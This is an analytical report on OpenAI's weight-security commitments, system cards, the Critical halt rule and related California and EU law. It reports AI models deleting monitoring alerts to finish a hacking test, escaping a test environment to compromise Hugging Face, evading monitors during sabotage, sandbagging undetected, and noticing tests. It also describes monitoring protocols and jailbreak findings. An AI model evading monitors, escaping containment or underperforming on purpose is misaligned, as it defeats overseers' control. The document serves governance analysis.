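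The single list in Appendix C.3 also treats the three Tracked Categories alike, though the likely thieves differ. Terrorists might want a model that helps novices make known biological weapons, but few terrorist groups are skilled hackers. A model that speeds up AI research would appeal to rival companies and governments, which can carry out much better attacks. Under the approach in the 2023 scenarios, OpenAI would presumably have needed stronger security for the research model.

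A common standard makes some sense because models often share the same servers and staff, and one model can be High in several categories at once. It also avoids the problem of a skilled thief who steals for someone else. But it works only if OpenAI designs it for the most capable likely thieves, and nothing in the list shows that it did.

The requirements are much more detailed than in 2023 but less closely tied to theft. OpenAI added requirements on suppliers, data centres, patching and round-the-clock monitoring, which Asset Protection did not mention. Independent auditors now have a definite role in checking security, so the Security team is no longer the only named assessor. OpenAI also removed its references to likely thieves, the list of named people and the explicit mention of algorithmic secrets. Least privilege probably still covers documents containing those secrets, since it applies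 to "systems and data", but the text does not say so.

The 2025 framework is more useful for judging whether OpenAI runs a competent security department. The 2023 scenarios came closer to specifying which thieves OpenAI's security should stop, but only in two examples with no security measures attached. Neither version sets graded security levels that an outsider could check. At High capability, OpenAI makes a general commitment to good security that includes a handful of checkable measures.

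### The case for general wording

One reasonable argument for writing the requirements this way is flexibility. Attackers change their methods quickly, while OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework only once a year. If the framework had required a particular kind of login device in 2025 and someone had then found a flaw in that device, OpenAI would have had to keep using it until the leadership approved an amendment. A detailed checklist can also lead a security team to spend its time on the listed items while the real weakness is somewhere else.

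The other argument is secrecy, because a document that explained where the weights are, who can access them and what triggers an alarm would be very useful to a thief. It would be irresponsible for OpenAI not to use its right to redact these details.

Both arguments are much stronger against publishing technical details than against publishing goals. OpenAI could promise that a well-funded criminal group would fail to copy the weights, and still be free to change every device and procedure it uses to keep that promise. A thief would learn little from the promise, except perhaps that OpenAI was less sure of stopping an intelligence service, which most thieves would already assume. Promising an annual audit or a cap on the number of people with access would reveal little more. A patching deadline is a harder case, because attackers could learn from it roughly how long a newly published flaw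 might stay open.

OpenAI's later conduct also weakens the secrecy argument. In 2026, the company disclosed that it encrypts the weights of unreleased models and uses multi-party approval, which is more than it had committed to in Appendix C.3.

Independent audits could let outsiders check OpenAI's security while keeping the details secret. An auditor can examine the confidential details, run or observe a test attack, and publish only whether the defences met a standard. OpenAI already requires independent audits and public summaries at High capability, so it would mainly need to add that standard. Auditors can currently confirm that OpenAI reviews access "regularly" and patches flaws consistently, but they have no agreed level of protection to judge it against.

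## What OpenAI reported when models reached High capability

When OpenAI published the current framework in April 2025, it wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The High security standard therefore did not apply to any model at first, but it applied to at least one within three months.

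### The June 2025 forecast

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, a post from 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It listed five kinds of precaution, the last of which was security. OpenAI said it protected its model weights with access control, infrastructure hardening (setting up servers and networks to give attackers fewer openings), egress controls (limits on what data can leave) and monitoring. It also reported having detection tools built specifically to catch the exfiltration of "high-risk" weights, an always-on team to respond to intrusions, staff who study likely attackers and a programme for insider risk.

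According to the post, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board had reviewed the approach, and initial versions of the plan already covered models such as o3 that were below the High threshold. At least some of these protections therefore did not depend on a High rating.

OpenAI also said that it tested frontier models during training to get "early and regular snapshots" of what they could do. This is more than the framework requires. If OpenAI has kept up this practice, it should usually learn well before launch that a model has reached High capability.

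### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with it, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it was treating the model as High as a precaution.

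The card's security section is two short paragraphs. OpenAI repeated the four kinds of control from June and added that its spending on security rises as its models become more capable. Elsewhere in the card, it mentioned, but didn't name, "additional security controls" to reduce the risk of someone stealing a "helpful-only" version of the model, one trained not to refuse. Protecting this version is a sensible priority because a thief wouldn't need to train away refusals.

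GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI treated its reasoning versions as High in biology. It also sold outside developers access to a High model for the first time, letting them build it into their own products. The security section is the same as ChatGPT agent's except for the model's name.

The GPT-5 system card reports that the evaluation group METR tested the model for three weeks before release and concluded that it was unlikely to pose serious risks from acting autonomously. But METR noted that if it had found such risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because they also arise from internal use and theft of the weights, which can happen before release. Timing also limits what a system card can reveal about security, because OpenAI publishes it at launch and describes its controls in the present tense. A reader can't tell whether those controls were in place in the months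 when the model was only on OpenAI's servers.

### The first High model in cybersecurity

In late 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for writing software, was below High in cybersecurity, but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first launch it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The model was also High in biology.

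As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI made this decision as a precaution, because it could not rule out High capability. In one set of tests, the model had to break into simulated computer networks. It succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had succeeded in just over half. In one scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the test blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI's testers had left the key exposed by mistake, and the method stopped working once they fixed this. Still, the model could sometimes defeat monitoring, which is one of the four controls OpenAI relies on to protect its weights.

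The security section doesn't mention any of this. It repeats the text from July 2025, including a reference to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a different product. OpenAI had put in the right name for GPT-5, so someone probably copied the section from the older card. The mistake suggests that nobody at OpenAI gave the section much thought, though it isn't evidence that the security itself was unchanged.

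OpenAI disclosed more about the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company. It warned that a model inclined to do this could plausibly succeed if it combined this level of hacking skill with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was so inclined. It had been monitoring the model's internal use only by checking activity afterward, and it admitted that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

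In the same card, OpenAI narrowed one of the framework's requirements. The main table calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy. It also said it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, so the requirement would depend on something OpenAI could not measure well. The clarification doesn't affect the security controls.

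### One paragraph, reused for a year

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family: Sol, the strongest model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had Sol attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

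The security section was now a single paragraph on page 79, at the end of the card. It named the same four controls and the same three security programmes as a year earlier. The only notable changes over the year were in how firmly OpenAI described what those programmes achieve:

| Date | Occasion | Tracked Categories at High | What the security programmes do about emerging threats |
|---|---|---|---|
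| June 2025 | Post on biology | None yet | They are "ensuring" that OpenAI identifies and blocks them quickly |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology | They "help ensure" this |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology | They "help ensure" this |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Biology, cybersecurity | They "help ensure" this |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Biology, cybersecurity | They "are intended to help" with this |

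The later wording is probably just more honest, since no security team can guarantee it will catch every threat. But OpenAI also dropped "always-on" after June 2025, and round-the-clock monitoring is one of the few practices in Appendix C.3 that an outsider could check.

None of the four security sections mentions Appendix C.3 or the High security standard, gives an audit result, or specifies what kind of attacker the controls should stop. OpenAI writes in all four that it protects its weights "as we have previously described", but the closest earlier description is the June 2025 post, which is even shorter. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model from 2026, as High in both categories. That model's system card has headings for biological and cybersecurity safeguards but no separate heading for security controls.

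OpenAI's actual security may well have improved a lot during this year. The company had good reason to spend more on it, and its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 mentions encrypted weights and multi-party approval. But OpenAI left these details out of the GPT-5.6 system card two months later. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, did name a specific measure, checkpoint encryption.

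### How much evidence OpenAI gave for other safeguards

The security sections contain no figures, unlike the sections on misuse, which contain many. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to try to get dangerous information out of the model. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. For GPT-5.3-Codex, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the system that screens requests and answers. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past the safeguards on many different prohibited requests.

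For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found worked 10% of the time at first and did not work after OpenAI strengthened its defences. OpenAI also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more.

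One reason for the imbalance is that OpenAI expected harm to come mainly from its users. The ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 cards describe the main route to severe biological harm as people persistently probing the model for dangerous information. Both cards also discuss risks that remain after the safeguards, such as experts disagreeing about what the model should withhold. Neither card includes stolen weights among these risks, and the equivalent list for GPT-5.3-Codex also omits them.

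This is fairly reasonable for biology, because a novice who needs help with laboratory work is unlikely to be able to break into OpenAI. However, someone more skilled could steal the weights and pass them on.

It is harder to justify for cybersecurity. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI identified mid-tier nation states, cyber-terrorist groups and criminal hacking operations as attackers who currently lack the skills or resources for a catastrophic attack. Some of them could plausibly try to steal a model that would give them what they lack. OpenAI doesn't say in the card's security paragraph whether its defences would stop them.

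### No model has been High in self-improvement

Self-improvement is the category in which the High security standard is the only listed requirement, so it would be the clearest test of how seriously OpenAI takes that standard. OpenAI has not yet faced that test. It rated GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and all three GPT-5.6 models below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also rates Astra below High, although the model solved 78% of a set of real debugging problems from OpenAI's research.

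Some of the evidence behind these ratings was weaker than it looked. OpenAI ruled out High capability for GPT-5.3-Codex using two tests. In one, the model had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made. In the other, it had to explain 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Five months later, with GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced both tests. The first was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. Some problems in the second turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions, which could have lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score and made it look less capable than it was.

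A mistaken rating would have made little practical difference to security, because GPT-5.3-Codex was already High in two other categories and therefore subject to the High security standard.

### Models whose weights OpenAI gave away

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Published weights cannot be protected from theft, so under its framework OpenAI could release them only if both models were below High in every Tracked Category.

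The ordinary versions were below the threshold. Because outsiders could retrain them, OpenAI also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High capability, so the security standard did not apply.

This was a much better test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests. But it covered only the training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and OpenAI can't take the weights back if someone finds a better one.

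### What an outsider can confirm

Anyone can check when OpenAI began treating models as High and in which categories. Each time, OpenAI has also publicly claimed to protect its weights with the same four kinds of control. These public claims have some value because they could later be shown to be false. If a theft led to an investigation that found no egress controls, OpenAI would have made a false statement in at least four system cards.

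Outsiders can't confirm that any of these controls works, or that OpenAI follows all 16 practices in Appendix C.3. If no theft of OpenAI's weights were publicly known, that would be weak evidence that the controls work, since a competent thief would try to leave no trace.

Some of the missing information may be in the Safeguards Reports. OpenAI says the safeguards section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card is a public summary of an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers.

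OpenAI has already worked around the same problem for its misuse safeguards. It gave the UK AI Security Institute two things it would not show the public: the exact wording of its internal policies and the reasoning of the AI model that screens answers. The institute used this access to attack the safeguards, and OpenAI published the outcome without the details of the attacks. The same arrangement could work for a test attack on OpenAI's model weights.

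## What happens at Critical capability

OpenAI can continue training a model at High capability as long as it follows its security practices, but at Critical capability it must stop training, at least temporarily. Both versions of the framework contain this rule, but they set different conditions for resuming. OpenAI first had to apply the rule in August 2026.

### The halt rule in 2023 and 2025

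In 2023, OpenAI committed to developing a model further only if its post-mitigation score was high or below. A model that scored critical without safety measures could stay in training if those measures lowered its score to high or below, and OpenAI promised to have them in place by the time the model reached critical. Work meant to make the model safer could continue during a halt. At critical only, OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin critical-level tasks, such as a major cyberattack, unless explicitly told to.

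OpenAI dropped post-mitigation scores in 2025, so it needed a different condition for continuing development. The framework's main table requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the framework requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. OpenAI therefore has to write a standard and then meet it, but the halt ends once the standard is written.

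The 2025 rule is weaker because OpenAI can end the halt by finishing a document that it writes and approves itself, whereas the 2023 rule would have required OpenAI to keep training stopped if a model failed its tests. The 2025 rule is stricter in one respect, because it has no exemption for safety work.

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, presumably to add the missing standard, so it did not plan to rely on the halt. It also promised to review the text at least once a year. A review was therefore due by April 2026, two months after OpenAI began treating models as High in cybersecurity. If OpenAI carried out that review, it left version 2 in force.

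A halt also does little to prevent theft. It stops a model from becoming more capable, but existing checkpoints stay on OpenAI's servers and would be just as useful to a thief. The rule's requirement for stronger protection during development matters more for securing the weights.

### An attack from inside

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. The danger came from models OpenAI was running itself rather than from thieves trying to get in. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI didn't catch the intrusion when it happened.

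OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the company's own infrastructure among the things a Critical model might hack, along with military and industrial systems. But many of the practices in the High security standard are meant to stop human intruders. Multi-factor authentication and managed laptops make it harder for a stranger to log in, but they do very little about a model already running on the company's servers. Against such a model, OpenAI depends on sandboxes, network barriers and monitoring.

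Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI was testing it separately, and within weeks OpenAI had reason to think that Astra was considerably better at hacking than its existing models.

### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI decided on the evening of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. The table lists what OpenAI reported stopping and continuing from July until the release.

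| Date (2026) | Rating of Astra | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | None announced | Use of frontier models on research computers where they could run code or reach the internet; reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | A more limited and secure way of running code, "fairly quickly" |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra work that did |
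| 18 August | Critical not ruled out | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run; a "significant number" of Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and testing |
| 28 August | Critical not ruled out | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Unrestricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities | Public release |

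The Critical rating rested mainly on tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it only for safety and to check its results. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

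Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. OpenAI could have used that finding to argue that the model was still only High. It chose the rating with stricter duties, which is some evidence that it took the framework seriously.

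### The controls OpenAI added

On 7 August, OpenAI announced isolated testing environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of weights, more monitoring, and sandboxes for running code. It explained some of these measures on 18 August.

The isolation rules cover any work that runs code written by a model, and any software that a model could compromise through its output, such as a program that opens files the model has produced. OpenAI designed the network barriers so that compromising one workload isn't enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed some shared services that might have been vulnerable and reduced "standing privileges", meaning access that remains active whether or not anyone needs it.

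Monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

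These are more exact than most practices in Appendix C.3. An auditor could examine a sample of alerts and see how long each took to handle, or whether staff paused the work when they should have.

OpenAI disclosed much less about protecting the weights. The system card mentions encryption and "enhanced access controls" for Astra's checkpoints but doesn't explain who holds the keys or how many people have access. It is also unclear how much of this was new. OpenAI had already reported in May that it encrypted the weights of unreleased models, so the August change may have been better encryption, wider use of it, or mostly a change to access controls.

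The card's section on security controls is only two paragraphs long. The first updates text that OpenAI had reused since 2025 and now mentions "dedicated detections and controls" against theft of the weights. The second covers network isolation and sandboxes, which OpenAI has continued to harden and test since the July incident. Neither paragraph gives an audit result, identifies the attackers that the controls should stop, or refers to a Critical standard.

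### How well the controls might hold

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI published two results that bear on whether these controls would work against Astra itself.

The first comes from a new test with 22 challenges, based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally. Astra broke through in 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. Astra's successes included one of three egress proxies, programs that filter what leaves a network. OpenAI relies partly on egress restrictions to keep its weights from leaving the company, so this result is somewhat worrying. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, because stronger barriers surround them. That is a reasonable way to build a system, but the test covers only the first layer. Testing all the layers together would show much more about whether Astra could get out.

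The second result is that Astra, when testers told it to avoid detection, could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI points out that the model was following instructions in these cases, and that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules on its own. Still, monitoring is supposed to be the backup for when a model's good behaviour fails, and it offers less protection if the model can evade it.

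By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which it rates Critical in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the new Astra is better than its predecessor at evading some monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz sees no sign of a plan to fix this and expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters. Monitors that can also see the model's actions still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

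OpenAI described the safeguards for the GPT-6.2 models as its "strongest" yet. It also improved its defences against unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains their own model on another model's answers. Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent it.

### Levels that OpenAI has not published

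The "strictest level of security safeguards" in OpenAI's 18 August post implies an internal scale that the framework doesn't contain. Some of that scale can be pieced together from what OpenAI requires for different kinds of work:

| Kind of work | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Running code that a model has written | Stronger sandboxes |
| Higher-risk research | More isolation from the internet and from internal networks |
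| Reinforcement learning, and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring of all such work |
| Any use of Astra with tools | Monitoring of all such use |
| Work with Astra or with models specialised in hacking, and all other cyber-related work | The "strictest level" of security safeguards |

These levels don't match the framework's two thresholds. OpenAI applies the strictest treatment to all cyber-related work, so a hacking test gets it even when the model has only High capability. This is sensible, because the danger a model poses inside the company depends on its task and tools as well as its capability, and a hacking test gives it a task that involves attacking something and the tools to do it. But someone who reads only the framework would get the wrong idea of how OpenAI decides what protection a model needs.

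OpenAI also separates High models from Critical ones in practice. When it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it rated both High in cybersecurity and biology and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts rather than those it had built for Astra.

None of OpenAI's later accounts of Astra defines the strictest level. The 1 September post describes new training, tests and monitoring but does not mention levels, and the system card's sections on internal use and security controls list measures but no scale. OpenAI's phrase for GPT-6.2, "strongest safeguards yet", does not show how strict the safeguards are either, because it compares them only with OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI could publish the number of levels and the criteria for assigning work to each while revealing very little to an attacker.

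### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements and continued the rest, so it did not halt development in the ordinary sense of the word. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, and described this as what the framework required, though the framework's word is "halt". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) interpreted the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development at the Critical threshold, and called OpenAI's pause the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety.

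The two-week pause was probably a response to the Hugging Face incident and would have happened even if Astra had been a weaker model, so it is weaker evidence of a halt at Critical capability than it seems. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause as having already happened. If it was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, two days before OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused this training, including some of Astra's, after the incident to harden its systems. The clearer effects of the Critical warning were the extra monitoring and the pause on Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI also held its largest run until 28 August, but it also gave the incident and the general pace of its research as reasons for slowing down.

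Whether OpenAI had to halt depends partly on when the duty began. The framework ties the duty to a model reaching the Critical threshold, and OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra had reached it until about 1 September. If the duty began only then, nothing OpenAI did in August was a breach. But by that date OpenAI had already restarted the large run, meant for future versions of Astra, and was two days from releasing Astra itself. OpenAI didn't halt after 1 September either, so it would have needed a finished standard by then to comply.

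The earlier date, 7 August, fits better with how OpenAI treats the High threshold, where being unable to rule out a capability is enough. It also fits the framework's call for extra safeguards on any model "forecasted to reach" Critical.

It's also unclear what OpenAI had to stop. "Further development" could mean all training of the model, any work that makes it more capable, or the training of its successors as well. The broadest reading would defeat the rule's purpose, because OpenAI can't work out how to contain a model without running it. The 2023 version avoided this problem by exempting safety work. OpenAI seems to have followed the older rule in August 2026, since it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first, but that doesn't explain why it also continued other Astra training.

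### Is there a Critical standard?

OpenAI's best defence is that it did not have to halt because it already had a standard. On 7 August it paused the Astra work that did not meet its "strengthened security control requirements", so some requirements existed by then. If those were the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified it within a day of needing it. From then on, only work that met the standard could continue, which is arguably the rule's purpose. A complete stop would have delayed the permitted work without making it safer.

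The company can also point to the "great cost and delays" that it said the slowdown caused to its research, and to its decision to hold back its largest run even though competitors were presumably not waiting. Before the launch, it followed the process set out in the framework. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

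The defence has a weak point, because the stronger requirements may have been unfinished on 7 August, when the halt should have begun if there was no standard yet. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" them since the Hugging Face incident, and that it was still moving Astra workloads over to them. It gave the main ones only as examples, so the list doesn't show that the standard was complete.

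The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard, and OpenAI usually says so when it commits to publishing something, as when it promises to "publicly acknowledge" any use of the marginal-risk clause. "Specified" could therefore refer to a confidential document. But the High security standard, which the same table refers to, is printed in an appendix, so a reader would expect to find the Critical standard there too, especially as OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. If a private document is enough, nobody outside OpenAI can tell when a halt should begin or end, which makes the framework's strictest rule one of the hardest to check.

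OpenAI's public posts might serve as the standard instead, and the 1 September post comes closest. Under a heading about the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, it sets two goals: OpenAI's safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission. These requirements are more specific about the harm to be prevented than anything in Appendix C.3.

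But the post has no equivalent goal for security against theft, although the framework asks for security controls as well as other safeguards. OpenAI's posts also don't explain whether the same requirements will apply to the next Critical model, or how OpenAI would decide that a model had failed them. The posts describe what OpenAI did for Astra, but they don't set a standard that would let readers predict what it would do for GPT-6.2.

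In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the 2023 version but warned that it was vague and relied on OpenAI "honoring its spirit". Mowshowitz also thought the Critical thresholds were too high, because a mistake at that level might be impossible to undo. Astra supports the first concern. OpenAI followed the spirit of the rule to a considerable extent, but it had so much freedom to interpret the text that the rule itself determined very little of what it did.

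Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the slowdown as part of a wider pattern. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but neither was stopping, and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". A company can pace its work without ever having to stop.

On the public evidence, OpenAI didn't do what most readers of the 2025 framework would have expected. It did not halt development, nor did it first publish a Critical standard or update the framework. It may have complied with the text if it had an adequate internal standard by early August. OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing the date it adopted one, even if it kept the contents secret.

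### How Astra would have fared under the 2023 rule

The 2023 version would instead have made OpenAI assess how dangerous Astra was with its safeguards on, and would have allowed public release only if that risk was medium or below. OpenAI's figures suggest that Astra might have met this requirement. With the normal safeguards, the model completed only 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack for a software flaw. It completed 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The 92% figure wouldn't necessarily have ruled out the release, because the 2023 framework accepted limiting access to trusted people as a possible safety measure.

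Continued training is harder to judge because some of the safeguards that restrict ordinary customers don't apply to a model in a research cluster. The Hugging Face incident happened with production safeguards switched off. OpenAI would have had to count its sandboxes and monitoring as the safety measures and show that they reduced the risk to high.

It would also have needed dependable evidence of alignment. Some of Astra's results were encouraging. In tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, on 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in about 9% of one set of simulated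 coding tasks, compared with under 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The evidence supported some confidence in Astra, but calling it dependable would have overstated it.

### The next Critical thresholds

The halt rule also applies to biology and self-improvement, and OpenAI appears to have started preparing earlier for biology than for cybersecurity. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI is developing four detailed scenarios of how an expert might misuse a Critical model to create a new biological threat. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, which helped it extend its list of possible safeguards. Astra scored below the Critical mark on all four current tests. If OpenAI turns this work into a published standard before a model reaches Critical capability, it will have met the expectation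 it set in 2025.

Critical capability may come sooner in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High in that category. By OpenAI's own reasoning in 2025, the security investments needed for a Critical model should be well advanced by now. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting the rating and called the extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing", but doubted that they would be enough when it mattered most. The halt would also be harder to carry out in this category, because a model that is Critical for self-improvement can do AI research without human help. OpenAI would have to stop both its staff and the model from working on the model's successors.

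## What California and EU law add

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and can change it. Protecting model weights used to be voluntary too. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI cited its spending on security for "proprietary and unreleased model weights." Within a year, California and the European Union had both introduced corresponding legal obligations. California mainly requires companies to keep the security commitments they choose to publish. The EU lists specific measures and expects each company to name the attackers it intends to stop.

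### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws).

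The Act sets no minimum standard for that security, so a developer could describe weak practices and still satisfy this clause, provided it followed them. But the developer must "comply with" what it publishes. If it publishes that two people must approve any access to the weights, and then lets one engineer copy them alone, it has broken the law.

The campaign group ARI criticised this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). ARI preferred New York's RAISE Act, which, in the version the legislature had passed, required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. A court can decide whether protections are reasonable even if the company has promised very little.

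The Act doesn't define "unreleased". It uses "deploy" for offering a model to customers, so "unreleased" most likely describes weights the company hasn't published, including the weights of models already on sale. Either way, the clause covers a model still in training. The 2025 framework is unclear about whether a model with High capability needs protection before launch, but California law requires OpenAI to at least publish and follow some practices for that period.

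Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks or manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule gives some legal weight to the short security sections in OpenAI's system cards. Developers can redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

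The duty to report stolen weights is narrow because a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copies a model's weights in March and first injures someone with the model's help in October, the Act, read literally, doesn't require a report until October. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. By October, the state has lost seven months in which it could have looked for the thieves or warned likely victims.

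The whistleblower rules may do more to expose weak security. Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents can tell the Attorney General if they reasonably believe their employer has broken the Act, and the employer may not punish them for it. The Act doesn't provide for routine inspections, so employees are probably the most likely source of evidence that a company isn't following its published practices.

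OpenAI lobbied against the Act in 2025. In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the company argued that the Act should go further. One expert suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how companies can meet this and other duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

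Commitment 6 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to protect a model throughout its life, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release stay acceptable. The duty ends only when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This is much clearer than the 2025 framework because it unambiguously covers a model that never goes on sale.

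Under the Code, a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, in which case a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause follows similar reasoning but is broader, because it can also apply when a rival only sells access to a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Measure 6.1 requires each company to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also account for the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. The measure doesn't explicitly require companies to cover foreign intelligence services, but a company whose model can attack hardened targets would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect attacks from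 them.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required at least SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. The final Code replaced this minimum with the Security Goal, which each company sets for itself, and mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance against which a company might compare its measures. A company can therefore choose a goal that suits its models and update it as attackers improve, but it can also choose a modest goal that is easy to meet.

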